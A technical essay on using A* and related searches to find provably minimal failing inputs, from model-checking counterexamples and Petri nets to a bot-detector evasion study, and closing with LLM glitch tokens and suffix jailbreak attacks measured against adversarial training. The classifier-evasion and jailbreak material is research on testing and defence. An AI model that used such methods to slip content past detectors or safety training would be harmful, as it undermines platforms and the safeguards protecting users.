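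A* has found provably minimal text when the tester has a complete description of the search space. In *A\*, shortest string decoding for non-idempotent semirings*, Gorman and Allauzen (2022) search the output of a speech recognizer, which is a graph of possible transcriptions with a probability on each path. Several paths can spell the same string, and the "shortest" string is the one whose paths have the highest total probability. Their heuristic adds up the probabilities of every way to finish a partial transcription. This total is at least as high as the probability of any single way, and higher probability means shorter distance, so the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. They prove that the method returns the shortest string. On 700 graphs from Google Voice Search, it visited only a small fraction of the states in the fully expanded graph.

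### A search that fails

Suppose a graph has two routes from the start S to a failing input G. The route S-A-G has two steps and S-B-C-G has three, and each step costs 1. The heuristic h is 5 at A and 0 everywhere else. The true remaining cost from A is 1, so h(A) is too high by 4.

A* expands S and queues A with f = 1 + 5 = 6 and B with f = 1. It expands B, then C with f = 2, then takes G off the queue with f = 3 and returns the three-change route while A is still waiting. The tester would report that the failure takes three changes when two are enough, and nothing in the run would reveal the mistake.

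Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) prove in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** that the excess cost is at most the largest overestimate along a cheapest path, provided that the search puts an expanded node back on the queue when it finds a cheaper way to reach it. In this example, the bound is 4 and the actual excess is 1.

Overestimates away from the cheapest path therefore don't stop A* from returning that path. If all costs are whole numbers, overestimates smaller than 1 don't stop it either, wherever they occur. For example, if h(A) = 1.5, then f(A) = 2.5, so A* expands A before it reaches G at f = 3, and returns the cheaper route.

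Dechter and Pearl's results also show how to repair a heuristic that is too high. If h is never more than β times the true remaining cost, dividing it by β makes it admissible. In this example β is 5, and dividing by 5 gives h(A) = 1, which is correct. But the tester has to know β or an upper limit on it, and proving such a limit may be as hard as finding an admissible heuristic.

This is a serious problem for heuristics learned by neural networks, which typically aren't admissible, as Futuhi and Sturtevant note. They trained networks on simplified versions of the Rubik's Cube with a penalty for overestimating, and got the rate of overestimates down to about one in a million. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) also trains networks to underestimate, and checks the result on validation data. A low error rate makes a wrong answer unlikely, but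 proving minimality requires ruling out errors at the few nodes on the cheapest path, and nobody knows in advance which nodes those are.

### Weighted A*

Even a good admissible heuristic can make A* slow. Dechter and Pearl point out that A* spends a disproportionate amount of time choosing between candidates that are roughly equal. Weighted A* gives up some of the guarantee in exchange for speed. It orders the queue by

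f(n) = g(n) + W · h(n), with W > 1,

so it prefers candidates that seem close to failing. If h is admissible, the failing input it returns costs at most W · C\*. The proof uses the same node n as before, which is on a cheapest path and on the queue at its lowest cost:

g(n) + W · h(n) ≤ g(n) + W · h\*(n) ≤ W · (g(n) + h\*(n)) = W · C\*.

Weighted A* takes a failing input off the queue only if its f is no higher than W times the cost of the cheapest failing input. This bound also gives a minimum cost for any failing input. If weighted A* with W = 2 returns a failing input of 12 words, no input of fewer than six words fails.

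With W = 2 in the five-word example, the three promising single words have f = 1 + 2 = 3. Once A* has expanded one of them, the failing pair has f = 2 and goes to the front of the queue. The search now expands two nodes however it breaks ties. The answer it finds has two words, which is the minimum, although the bound guarantees only that it has at most four.

In *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality* (2019), Holte, Majadas and colleagues measured how often the bound is this pessimistic. They ran weighted A* on 568 problems from planning competitions with six admissible heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the heuristics, at least half the solutions were optimal at every weight, and three-quarters cost less than 1.15 times the minimum. Even at W = 16, no solution cost more than four times the minimum. They included only problems that could be solved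 within half an hour under every setting, so results on harder problems might be worse.

A tester can't rely on such averages for a particular input, but can often tighten the bound after the search finishes. If h is admissible, the lowest unweighted g + h left on the queue is a lower bound on C\*. In the five-word example, that value is 2 when weighted A* stops, which proves that the two-word answer is a minimum.

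Holte and colleagues also derive a bound from F, the largest weighted f of any node the search took off the queue. F is at most W · C\*, so the minimum cost C\* is at least F/W. In one of their examples, W is 10, F is 182, and the search returns a solution that costs 22. The minimum is therefore at least 18.2 (it is actually 20), so the solution costs at most about 1.2 times the minimum. The original guarantee was ten times the minimum.

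### Evading a bot detector at the lowest cost

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, used A* to find the cheapest failing inputs for a classifier that labeled Twitter accounts as bots or humans. A failing input was a bot account that the classifier labeled as human. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of an account and compares the total with a threshold. It was trained on 1,160 accounts from 2016 and had an accuracy of 88%, compared with 65% for a simple baseline. The searches started from the 41 accounts in the 129-account test set that the classifier labeled as bots.

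Kulynych and colleagues sorted each numerical feature, such as the number of replies or the age of the account, into 20 buckets. Each change either moved a numerical feature to a neighbouring bucket or added or removed an app the account had used to post. Each change cost 2 because it flipped two bits in the encoded account, so a path's cost was twice its number of changes.

Their heuristic closely resembles the one in the five-word example. It divides the distance between the account's total and the threshold by the largest absolute weight in the model. This gives the smallest change that would cross the threshold if every feature could take any value. Real accounts have fewer options, and a path of separate steps is never shorter than a straight line, so the heuristic can't overestimate. It requires the model's weights, which an outside attacker may not have.

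On average, 2.2 changes were enough to make the detector classify a bot as human. When Kulynych and colleagues also required the detector to be at least 75% confident that the account was human, the average rose to 3.9. For one account, removing an app and moving the number of favourites up one bucket raised the detector's confidence from 12% to 54%.

These are true minimum costs for the changes the search allowed. The straight-line distance alone would have been a poor substitute, because the minimum cost was up to 26 times higher in the basic attack and up to 486 times higher in the high-confidence one.

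A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search in the basic attack and 2 to 31 times fewer in the high-confidence attack. Uniform-cost search still sometimes finished sooner, which Kulynych and colleagues attribute to their Python implementation.

They also ran weighted A* with weights of 2, 3, 5 and 10. A weight of 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude. In the basic attack every answer was still a minimum, and in the high-confidence attack a few were up to 1.2 times the minimum. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best-scoring node, did about as well as a weight of 10. But it has no guarantee, so they could judge its answers only by comparing them with the true minimum.

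The choice of heuristic greatly affected how much work A* did. Kulynych and colleagues repeated the basic attack with two other distance measures, L2 and L∞, adjusting the cost of a change to match. Both heuristics were admissible, but their values were small relative to the cost of a single change. The L2 heuristic averaged 0.52 when a change cost 1.41, and the L∞ heuristic averaged 0.059 when a change cost 1, compared with 2.18 for the original heuristic when a change cost 2. With the weaker heuristics, A* often had to explore every node at one cost before moving on to the next, much like uniform-cost search, and took about as long.

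A baseline run replaced the heuristic with random numbers between 0 and 2, and its answers cost up to 11 times the minimum. This is hard to reconcile with A*'s ranking by f = g + h. An account that the detector still classifies as a bot needs at least one more change, which costs 2, so a number between 0 and 2 can't overestimate its remaining cost. The random numbers can overestimate only for accounts that already evade the detector, and by at most 2. A* should then return an answer that costs at most 2 more than the minimum, and so at most twice the minimum, since the minimum is at least 2. Something else must have differed in that run, so the result is weak evidence of how much a bad heuristic raises the cost of A*'s answers.

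A more informative test used a non-linear detector, a support vector machine, with the same accuracy of 88%. Computing the exact distance to its threshold takes a lot of computation, so Kulynych and colleagues approximated the detector with a linear model around each account. The resulting heuristic can overestimate the remaining cost, but A* still found a minimum every time, which they confirmed with uniform-cost search. A later bound by Futuhi and Sturtevant may explain why. Every path cost is a multiple of 2, so overestimates below 2 along a cheapest path can't change the answer. The approximate heuristic was also slow to compute, and A* saved no time overall unless they used a weight above 2.

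Costs can also be measured in money. Kulynych and colleagues priced each purchased tweet or reply at about $2 and each retweet or like at about $0.025, and allowed an attacker only to add these. They used uniform-cost search because they had no admissible heuristic for these prices. Evasion was possible for 70% of the accounts, at an average minimum cost of $35.70. The 75% confidence requirement reduced that share to 19% and raised the average to $57.60.

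A minimum for one detector isn't necessarily a failing input for another. When Kulynych and colleagues tested the accounts from the basic attack on four other models trained on the same data, between 38% and 74% also passed as human. For accounts from the high-confidence attack, which had more changes, the range was 84% to 100%.

Their last experiment had no admissible heuristic. They tried to disguise encrypted web traffic by adding dummy packets, so that a classifier couldn't tell whether a user was visiting a monitored website. They assumed that the user could see the classifier's score but not its weights, and used hill climbing on that score. This succeeded for all 577 recordings of traffic, adding an average of 12 packets and at most 52, while existing defences added up to 3,000. The packet counts from hill climbing are only upper bounds on the minimum.

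## Where do verification tools get admissible heuristics?

Verification tools usually get admissible heuristics by simplifying the system. They drop some of the rules that make it hard to analyse, find the smallest failing input under the remaining rules, and use its size as a lower bound for the full system. This requires an exact description of the system.

### Model checking and counterexamples

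A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and a property the system should have, then searches for a violation among the states the system can reach. A state records everything relevant about the system at one moment, such as the contents of each message queue. If the model checker reaches a state that violates the property, it reports a *counterexample*, the sequence of steps from the initial state to the violation. A counterexample is a failing input whose fragments are steps, and the test function checks a state exactly, without a judge model.

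The dining philosophers problem is a standard example of deadlock, a state in which no process can take another step. Several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat and picks them up one at a time. If they all pick up their left forks at once, they wait forever for the right ones.

A safety property requires that a system never reach a bad state. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as an answer to every request. A counterexample to a liveness property is usually a path into a loop that the system could repeat forever. Shortest-path search applies most directly to safety properties, because it only has to reach one bad state.

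Engineers mostly use counterexamples for debugging, and long ones are hard to read. In *Directed explicit-state model checking in the validation of communication protocols*, Edelkamp, Leue and Lluch Lafuente (2004) blame unnecessarily long counterexamples on the "naive" search algorithms in model checkers. Model checkers usually use depth-first search, which needs little memory. On the dining philosophers problem with eight philosophers, the model checker SPIN used depth-first search and reported a deadlock after 1,362 steps, although the shortest route to a deadlock takes 34.

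Finding any error quickly and finding a short counterexample are different tasks. A university course description, *Spezialvorlesung Sommersemester 2007*, treats them as two phases that need different search strategies. In *Trail-Directed Model Checking*, Edelkamp, Lluch-Lafuente and Leue use heuristic search for the second phase, to shorten a counterexample that another search has already found.

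### Shortest counterexamples without a heuristic

Breadth-first search finds a shortest counterexample, but it uses a lot of memory because it stores the states it has seen. In *Directed Explicit Model Checking with HSF-SPIN* (Edelkamp, Lluch Lafuente and Leue, 2001), it expanded 1,801 states on the dining philosophers problem with eight philosophers, and it couldn't solve the problem with twelve using 512 megabytes of memory.

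Bounded model checking avoids listing states one by one. Araújo, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Counterexample Guided Inductive Optimization Applied to Mobile Robots Path Planning (Extended Version)*, describe how it "unrolls" a system for a fixed number of steps and turns the result into a logical formula. For a failure after exactly i steps, the formula is

Fᵢ = I(s₀) ∧ γ(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ γ(sᵢ₋₁,sᵢ) ∧ ¬φ(sᵢ).

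Here I(s₀) means that s₀ is an initial state, γ(s,s′) means that the system can move from s to s′ in one step, and φ is the property. A program called a solver then looks for states that make the formula true. If it finds some, they form a counterexample with i steps. If it proves that none exist, there is no counterexample with exactly i steps.

With a bound of k, the model checker joins F₀ through Fₖ with "or". If the solver proves that this combined formula can't be true, no counterexample has k steps or fewer. If it finds a counterexample, its length may be anything up to k. An engineer who starts with k = 20 may therefore get a 17-step counterexample when a 9-step one exists.

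Starting at k = 0 and raising k by one solves this problem. The first k with a counterexample is the minimum, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller k. An engineer who runs out of time after ruling out k = 12 still has a lower bound of 13 steps. The formula grows with k, which usually makes it harder to solve.

The engineer can also start from a known counterexample and search for shorter ones. If it has 17 steps, the solver can look for one with at most 16, and so on until it proves that nothing shorter exists. Araújo and colleagues use this approach to find the shortest paths for robots. The solver keeps looking for a path around the obstacles that is shorter than the best so far, until it proves that none exists. The best path is then optimal for the chosen number of corner points and the chosen precision of their coordinates. The program starts with whole-number coordinates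 and then adds decimal places, so each proof covers only paths whose corner points lie on one grid.

### Directed model checking

Directed model checking adds a heuristic that estimates how many steps separate a state from a violation. HSF-SPIN, which Edelkamp and colleagues built on SPIN, derives this estimate from the formula that describes the failure. Its main rules are:

- For "queue q is full", count the free places in q.
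- For "queue q is empty", count the messages in q.
- For "process i is at point s in its program", take the fewest steps from its current point to s in that process's own state diagram, ignoring all other processes.
- For "A or B", take the smaller of the two estimates.
- For "A and B", add the two estimates.

The heuristic can be inadmissible because it adds the estimates for conditions joined by "and". Suppose the failure requires q to be full and process 2 to be at point s. If q has three free places and process 2 is five steps from s, the heuristic returns 8. But if process 2 sends three messages to q on its way to s, five steps are enough. The larger of the two estimates, 5, is a lower bound whenever each estimate is, because both conditions must hold in the end. Edelkamp and colleagues note that the maximum gives a lower bound, but they define the heuristic with the sum.

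The sum is admissible if each condition concerns the position of a different process and only one process can move at a time, because no step can then help with two conditions at once. In that case, it is also a tighter bound than the maximum.

Deadlocks are harder, because nobody knows in advance which combination of process states will deadlock. One heuristic in HSF-SPIN counts the processes that can still move. This isn't strictly admissible either, because one step can block two processes. For example, two processes may both be ready to read the last message in a queue. If one takes it and then needs another, both are blocked, and the count drops from 2 to 0 in one step.

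The table shows five of the test systems. The deadlock searches, for the philosophers and for a program that solves the stable marriage problem, used the count of active processes as the heuristic, and the other searches used the formula-based heuristic. A* found a shortest counterexample in all five.

| System | Steps in shortest counterexample | States expanded, breadth-first | States expanded, A* | States expanded, greedy | Steps in greedy counterexample |
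|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight philosophers | 34 | 1,801 | 41 | 249 | 66 |
| Stable marriage | 62 | 403,311 | 333,529 | 6,281 | 112 |
| Telephone system | 67 | 31,792 | 228 | 65 | 67 |
| Elevator | 205 | 228,479 | 227,868 | 16,955 | 493 |
| Relay circuit | 12 | 707 | 665 | 151 | 120 |

A* saved more work when the heuristic was more informative. In the telephone system, the target state fixes the positions of four processes, so the estimates vary a lot from state to state, and A* expanded less than 1% as many states as breadth-first search. The elevator property involves only whether the door is open and whether the elevator has stopped, so the estimates range only from 0 to 2, and A* saved almost no work.

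Greedy search, which doesn't guarantee a shortest counterexample, expanded fewer states than A* on four of the five systems. It found a shortest counterexample for the telephone system, but its counterexample for the relay circuit was ten times longer than necessary.

An inadmissible heuristic can lead A* to a counterexample that isn't minimal. On the Group Address Registration Protocol, A* with the formula-based deadlock heuristic expanded only 53 states, compared with 834 for breadth-first search. Its counterexample had 18 steps, two more than the one breadth-first search found. Edelkamp and colleagues state that A* finds optimal solutions in these experiments, but their own figures for this protocol contradict that. With the count of active processes as its heuristic, A* found a 16-step counterexample, but it expanded 1,145 states, more than breadth-first search.

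### Relaxing the problem

The distance in a process's own state diagram is a lower bound because it comes from an easier problem. Process 2 may have to wait for a message before it can move in the real system, but the simplified system removes that requirement. A version of a system that allows everything the real system allows, and possibly more, is called a *relaxation*.

The minimum cost h(n) of reaching a failure from state n in a relaxation is always an admissible heuristic, provided that no step has a higher cost than in the real system. Any real path from n to a failure is also a path in the relaxation, so h(n) can't exceed the minimum cost in the real system. The heuristic is also consistent. If the real system can step from m to n at cost c, the relaxation can take that step at cost c or less and then follow a minimum-cost path from n, so h(m) ≤ c + h(n).

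The heuristic for the Twitter bot detector, which let each feature of an account take any value, came from a relaxation of this kind.

A relaxation gives a lower bound only if the tester finds its lowest-cost solution or a lower bound on that solution's cost. AI planning, which looks for sequences of actions that reach a goal, illustrates this. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2011) describes benchmark problems for a planning competition, including a set from model checking. In the simplest planning language, each action adds some facts and deletes others. A common relaxation ignores the deletions, so in the dining philosophers problem, a fork stays available after a philosopher picks it up.

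The length of the shortest relaxed plan, which planning researchers call h⁺, is admissible. But computing it is also hard, so planners often use any short relaxed plan instead. That plan may be longer than the shortest real plan, in which case its length is an overestimate.

Choosing a relaxation also involves a trade-off between accuracy and speed. A relaxation that removes every obstacle gives h = 0, which is easy to compute but doesn't help the search. A relaxation that keeps nearly all the rules gives good estimates, but solving it for each state may take longer than searching without a heuristic.

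### Directed reachability in Petri nets

*Directed Reachability for Infinite-State Systems* (Blondin, Haase and Offtermatt, 2020) applies the recipe to Petri nets, a common model of concurrent programs. A Petri net has *places* that hold tokens and *transitions* that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. A transition can fire only if the places it draws from hold enough tokens. A *marking* is the number of tokens in each place. When a Petri net models a program, a place might stand for a line of code and its tokens for the threads at that line.

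Firing transitions changes one marking into another, and the question is whether some sequence of firings leads to a particular marking, such as an error. There may be infinitely many markings because the number of tokens is unlimited. The question is decidable, but the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

Blondin and colleagues relax the rules in two ways. Places may hold a negative number of tokens, and a transition may fire a fraction of a time. The order of firing then no longer matters, only the total amount by which each transition fires. The cheapest relaxed route from a marking m to the target is the solution of a linear program:

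minimize Σ λ(t) · σ(t), subject to m + Σ σ(t) · Δ(t) = target and σ(t) ≥ 0.

Here σ(t) is the total amount by which transition t fires, λ(t) is its cost, and Δ(t) is the change it makes to the marking. Standard software solves such programs quickly.

Their example has two places and three transitions, each with a cost of 1. Transition t₁ adds a token to the first place. Transition t₂ needs a token in the first place, leaves it there and adds one to the second place. Transition t₃ removes a token from the first place. The search starts with both places empty, written (0,0), and the target is (0,1).

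The shortest route is t₁, t₂, t₃. The relaxation does not account for t₂ needing a token in the first place, so t₂ alone is enough in the relaxation, which gives h = 1 at the start. The table lists every marking that A* generates.

| Marking | g | h | f | True remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| (2,0) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
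| (0,1), the target | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (2,1) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| (1,2) | 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

A* takes only (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and the target off the queue. Breadth-first search would take off five to eight markings, depending on the order in which it tests the markings three steps away. Depth-first search might add tokens to the first place forever.

The last row shows that the relaxation can also rule out markings. No transition removes a token from the second place, so a marking with two tokens there can never reach the target. The linear program therefore has no solution, and the search can drop the marking. If the search drops every marking on the queue this way, it has proved the target unreachable, even when the net has infinitely many markings.

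These heuristics also help greedy search, which can otherwise run forever in an infinite graph. Blondin and colleagues prove that the heuristics' estimates grow without limit along any infinite path that never repeats a marking. Greedy search therefore eventually abandons such a path, and always finds the target if it is reachable.

Blondin and colleagues gave their tool, FastForward, 60 seconds for each problem. The main set had 127 problems on nets from earlier verification benchmarks, with a median of 306 places and 3,137 transitions. They set each target by firing up to 100 random transitions and recording the resulting marking. Greedy search solved the most problems in this set, while A* did slightly better on 30 problems from program synthesis. Both searches beat LoLA, an established model checker, on both sets.

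In a third set of 61 problems, the task was only to decide whether a marking with at least a given number of tokens is reachable. With the time limit raised to ten minutes, A* was the only method that solved them all.

In a comparison by Blondin and colleagues, greedy search found a shortest solution for 60 of 83 problems. LoLA, which doesn't search in order of length, found one for 28 of 43, and one of its solutions was 53 transitions longer than the one A* found. Greedy search's result suggests that a good heuristic often leads to a shortest counterexample even when the search doesn't guarantee one.

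Of the relaxations Blondin and colleagues tried, the one that allows fractional firing but forbids negative tokens gave estimates closest to the true distances, but they took so much longer to compute that the search did not benefit. Uniform-cost search, which computes no heuristic, was sometimes competitive when the target was close.

### Verifying neural networks as a game

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, look for the smallest change that makes a neural network misclassify a video. They measure the change in the video's *optical flow*, which describes how each part of the picture appears to move between frames. The distance to the nearest flow that causes a misclassification is called the *maximum safe radius*, because no smaller change causes one.

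There are infinitely many possible changes, so Wu and Kwiatkowska restrict the search to a grid on which flow values change only in steps of size τ. They describe the search as a turn-based game for two players. The first player picks the pair of neighbouring frames whose flow to change, and the second picks which values to raise or lower by τ. The players cooperate, so their best joint strategy leads to the nearest failing point on the grid. The method adapts DeepGame, an earlier framework that verifies image classifiers in the same way.

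Two methods bound the distance to the nearest misclassified video. A gradient-based attack, which uses the network's sensitivity to each part of the input, searches for any misclassified video, and the distance to the one it finds is an upper bound. A* searches the tree of moves in the game and gives a lower bound that rises as it rules out nearby points.

For a video of a hammer throw, the upper bound after 20 iterations was 5,670.31 and the lower bound after 1,000 iterations of A* was 52.95. The true radius could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of 107. Each A* iteration took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown.

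The choice of heuristic may explain part of the gap. Wu and Kwiatkowska use the width of a grid cell as the estimated remaining distance for every state. Adding the same number to every state's cost doesn't change their order, so A* explores them just as uniform-cost search would. The linear programs for Petri nets, by contrast, give a different estimate for each marking.

Limiting the kind of change makes the search easier. When the only allowed change was to brighten every pixel of a frame by the same amount, the lower bound reached 548.68 in ten iterations. That larger bound applies only to these brightness changes, not to other changes of the same size.

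The guarantee also depends on what happens between grid points. If r is the true radius, R is the smallest distance to a failing grid point and w is the width of a grid cell, then the error bound is

R − w/2 ≤ r ≤ R.

The upper limit holds because a failing grid point is a real failing input. The lower limit holds only if no failure lies between passing grid points. To rule out such failures, Wu and Kwiatkowska assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning the score for each class changes by at most a constant times the change in the input.

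Suppose that at some grid point the network scores the correct class 6 points above any other. If each unit of change to the input can lower the correct class's score by at most 2 points and raise any other by at most 1, the lead shrinks by at most 3 points per unit. No change smaller than 2 units can then alter the label, so the grid is fine enough around that point if every input the point has to cover is less than 2 units away.

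This has to hold around every grid point the proof relies on, but the lead shrinks towards zero near the boundary between two classes, so a grid that is fine enough around the original video may be too coarse there. The constants also have to be true upper limits, since an estimate from a sample of inputs could be too low.

Wu and Kwiatkowska state their condition on the grid in terms of distances between videos, but the grid consists of optical flows. The relation between the two depends on the program that computes the flow. They leave this relation open, so their argument from the grid to all possible changes is missing a step.

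The correction of w/2 can be large as well. For the distance measure in the hammer-throw example, w is τ times the square root of the number of dimensions. With 224 × 224 values, w is 224τ, so the correction is 112 single steps. Wu and Kwiatkowska present 52.95 as a safe radius for every change, on the grid or off it, but their error bound supports this only if 52.95 already includes the correction.

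### Learned heuristics

If no useful relaxation is available, a tester can train a neural network to estimate the remaining cost. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* uses three safeguards against overestimates and tests them on puzzles. First, it reduces each training target by 0.1. Second, it penalizes an overestimate 100 times as heavily as an equal underestimate. Third, after training, it subtracts the largest overestimate found on 10,000 validation positions from all later estimates.

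On the sliding-tile 8-puzzle, a network with ordinary training overestimated the number of moves needed to solve 34% of the test positions, while the network with all three safeguards produced no observed overestimates. On a 2×2 Rubik's Cube, A* with the calibrated network solved 58% of positions within 1,000 expansions, compared with 2% for h = 0. The reduction in expansions on the 8-puzzle is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives 1.9% and its results section gives 21.1%.

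The third safeguard can correct the network's estimates by too little, although the paper calls the correction conservative. To make a validation position, the program starts from the solved puzzle and applies random moves, then treats the number of moves as the cost of solving it. Some moves cancel out, so the true cost may be lower. Suppose ten random moves leave a cube only four moves from the solution and the network predicts seven. The estimate is three too high, but the program compares 7 with 10 and records no overestimate.

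The check on the Rubik's Cube has a similar weakness. The lengths of the shortest solutions weren't available, so the paper compared the estimates with either the number of random moves or the length of the solution found with the calibrated heuristic. That solution is known to be the shortest only if the heuristic is admissible, which is what the check was meant to establish.

Even a correct check on a sample would not rule out overestimates. If the heuristic overestimates none of 10,000 random positions, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The 2×2 cube has about 3.7 million positions, so the heuristic could still overestimate roughly 1,100 of them.

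The paper also tested all 512 positions of 3×3 Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a cell switches it and its neighbours on or off. The network with ordinary training overestimated the number of moves needed to solve 13.48% of them, although it had made no overestimates on the paper's random sample for the same puzzle. The calibrated network made none on the 512 positions, which proves that this particular heuristic is admissible. But the proof required breadth-first search to compute the exact number of moves for every position, which makes the heuristic unnecessary for this puzzle.

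## Can anyone prove that no shorter prompt makes a language model fail?

Proving that no shorter prompt makes a large language model fail is practical only when the known failing prompt has two or three tokens. For longer prompts, there are too many shorter ones to test, and nobody seems to have found a sound way to rule them out without testing each one. Researchers have proved narrower claims about a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model, or about the answers a model can give to one fixed prompt.

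### The cost of testing every prompt

A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ possible prompts of n tokens. The table shows how long it would take to test them all at 1,000 queries a second, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (a round number) and for the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompt length | Prompts, 50,000 tokens | Time | Prompts, 128,256 tokens | Time |
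|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 seconds | 128,256 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 29 days | 16.4 billion | 190 days |
| 3 | 125 trillion | 4,000 years | 2.1 quadrillion | 67,000 years |

These figures leave out the time a judge model needs to label each answer. They also slightly overstate the number of prompts a user can type, because the tokenizer merges some pairs of tokens into one.

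Several groups have run the one-token scan to look for *glitch tokens*, vocabulary entries that a model handles wrongly even in a simple request. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes them to irregularities in training, such as tokens that rarely appear in the training data. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about the game studio Nitrome that OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 answered properly. Removing one space made "TheNitrome" a single token, and the model started to discuss curry.

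In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. They called a token a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 22,026 tokens, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B failed on 29,451, or 11.86%. Li and colleagues used the same three tasks on 182,517 tokens from three older tokenizers and found 7,895 glitch tokens, or about 4.3%. The share probably depends a lot on the models and on the wording of the tasks. Language models are often bad at counting characters, so the third task may also catch tokens that cause no other trouble.

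Such a scan tests single tokens in one slot of a fixed request. Each glitch token it finds is a minimum failing input for that slot, because nothing shorter than one token can fill it. A tester could run the same scan with a judge that looks for harmful answers. If no token produced a harmful answer, the shortest failing input would have at least two tokens.

A complete scan also shows whether a repair works. Tang and colleagues first tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the tokenizer rules that build them, so that the model would receive shorter, ordinary tokens. This fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. But some ordinary tokens are built from glitch tokens, and the deletion broke 9.73% of the tokens that had worked before, raising the total share of glitch tokens from 17.17% to 18.91%. Rechecking only the known failures would have missed this damage. Their final method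 replaces each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text and leaves the other tokens unchanged. It fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, and the full scan found no ordinary token that it broke.

Li and colleagues also built a faster method, GlitchHunter, which relies on glitch tokens tending to have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It needed 73.40% fewer queries than a full scan but found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens on average. A full scan of single tokens is quick enough that giving up the proof hardly seems worth it. The savings would matter more for pairs, where a full scan takes weeks.

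### Why A* doesn't help with a black box

Suppose a tester can send prompts to a model and label the answers, but knows nothing about how the model works. For A* to prove that a failing prompt is the shortest, its heuristic h must never overestimate how many more tokens are needed to reach a failure. A passing prompt needs at least one more token to fail, so h = 1 is safe, but h = 2 isn't, because an untested one-token extension might fail. Every passing prompt of length g therefore gets f = g + 1, and A* takes prompts off the queue in order of length, as uniform-cost search does.

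Without further knowledge of the model, proving that no shorter prompt fails requires testing every shorter prompt, even with a cleverer search. Suppose a search returns a five-token prompt as the shortest failing one without having tested some four-token prompt x. Another model could give the same answers to every prompt the search tested and also fail on x. The search would return the same result for that model, and it would be wrong.

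A single test could rule out every three-token prompt if the tester knew that failure was monotone, meaning that adding tokens to a failing prompt never made it pass. The tester would write out the whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens three times in a row. This prompt contains all 125 trillion three-token prompts as subsequences, so if it passed, none of them could fail. The test would be unreliable for a real language model, which may well treat 150,000 unrelated tokens as noise, so the long prompt could pass even though a three-token prompt fails.

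A limit on how far one token can move the judge's score would be more useful. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, failure starts at 0.5, and adding a token has been proved never to raise the score by more than 0.05. A prompt that scores 0.2 would need at least six more tokens to fail, so h = 6 would be admissible. If the empty prompt scored 0, that one test would prove that no prompt of fewer than ten tokens fails. The heuristic for the Twitter bot detector relied on a limit of this kind.

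Nobody appears to have proved a useful limit of this kind for a large language model. It would have to hold for every token in every context. If one token in one context raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6, the limit is at least 0.5, and the heuristic can never exceed 1. Glitch tokens suggest that such jumps happen. Exact methods have found true minimum changes for small image classifiers, but language models are far larger. Proofs for text have covered much narrower cases, such as replacing words in a text classifier's input with synonyms from a fixed list.

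Access to the model's weights isn't enough by itself to prove that no shorter prompt causes a failure. It lets a tester compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change in a token's representation would affect the output. *GlitchMiner* uses them to search for glitch tokens without scanning the whole vocabulary. But replacing one token with another is a large change, so a tester can use gradients to choose which tokens to try first but not to rule any out.

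A tester could also look for a lower bound in a relaxation, as verification tools do. The natural relaxation lets each position in the prompt hold any list of numbers, not just the lists that stand for real tokens. Researchers already search this larger space for attacks because it is easier to search than real text, as Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. However, an attack found there gives only an upper bound on the relaxed minimum, which doesn't bound the length of the shortest real prompt that makes the model fail. A lower bound requires proof that no shorter relaxed input fails. Even with such a proof, the bound may be only a single position, because free choice of the numbers makes an attacker very powerful.

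### Measured success at different lengths

Without a proof, testers can still measure how often attacks of a given length succeed. Fu and colleagues did this for suffix attacks, which append a string of tokens to a harmful request to make the model comply. They used adversarial training, which means generating attacks and training the model to refuse them. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens.

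Attack success rose with the ratio

√(suffix length in the test) ÷ (suffix length in training).

By this measure, an attack four times as long needs training suffixes only twice as long. The correlation between this ratio and the success rate was above 0.7 for all five models when testing and training used the same attack method. It was often weaker for other attack methods, and it was zero for Llama 3 8B under one of them. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

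Fu and colleagues also prove a theorem involving the same ratio. It puts an upper limit on the average error under attack of a one-layer linear model that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. The average can stay low even if a few short inputs cause large errors, so the theorem doesn't establish a length below which every input is safe, even for this simple model.

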